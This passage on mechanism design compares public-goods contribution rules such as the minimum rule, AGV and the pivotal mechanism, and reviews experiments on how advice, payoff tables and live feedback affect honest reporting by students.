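The threat of canceling both contributions is too harsh to deter small shortfalls. If Dora chooses $10 and Emil $8, she still prefers to approve, so he can give a little less than she does without punishment. Under the minimum rule, students gave 77 percent of their tokens in the first round and 98 percent by the fifth. Two assistants who read the students' written explanations classed a fifth of the students as comparing equal contributions and a sixth as minimizing regret, but they often disagreed about individual students.

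The rule is not secure, because any pair of equal choices is also an equilibrium. Its success is further evidence that people don't always end up in a bad equilibrium when a rule has one.

This is the only experiment here in which subjects openly contributed to a public good, but it doesn't test honesty about private values, because both students had the same payoffs and knew it. Masuda and colleagues show that the rule also works in theory when the good is worth different amounts to the two people, as long as a dollar contributed is worth less than a dollar to each and more than a dollar to both together. But both would give everything, so a planner couldn't tell from their contributions who valued the good more. The rule is useful when the planner already knows that the good is worth buying and only needs to stop free riding.

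### Advice, practice and live feedback

Explaining the existing rule better would be easier than changing it. Under a strategy-proof rule, an organizer can truthfully tell people that they can't gain by lying alone. Under AGV, the organizer has to add the condition that everyone else is honest too. Hoffmann and Renes gave their subjects this advice and many still misreported, though more might have misreported without it.

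People also have to believe the advice, and they won't if they suspect that the organizer will use their answers to raise their bills. An organizer who explained the pivotal mechanism honestly would have to admit that most lies make no difference to the person who tells them, which gives people little reason to answer carefully. The explanation of the secure rule for the park is more persuasive because every lie costs the liar money.

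Payoff tables, which show people the consequences of their reports, made reporting more honest in some experiments on the pivotal mechanism but not in others. Practice with sample calculations didn't help.

Live feedback, the last version in the experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez, is more promising. Students could change their reports until time ran out. They saw what they would earn from each possible report and what their partner was currently reporting, so they no longer had to guess. The partner's report also kept changing, and only the honest report was always a best reply. In 73 percent of cases, only the honest report was a best reply to everything the partner had tried, compared with 13 percent for students who saw a single final report. Those students were also less often honest.

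Only 24 students used this version, and they played in pairs. An organizer could probably provide such feedback online. The researchers mention that school-choice systems in Wake County, North Carolina, and in Inner Mongolia have offered something similar.

Feedback could also help people collude. In this experiment, two students could not both gain by lying together, because the honest result was already efficient. But under the pivotal mechanism, Fay and Gus could watch each other's reports rise to 20 and see their taxes disappear, without agreeing on anything beforehand.
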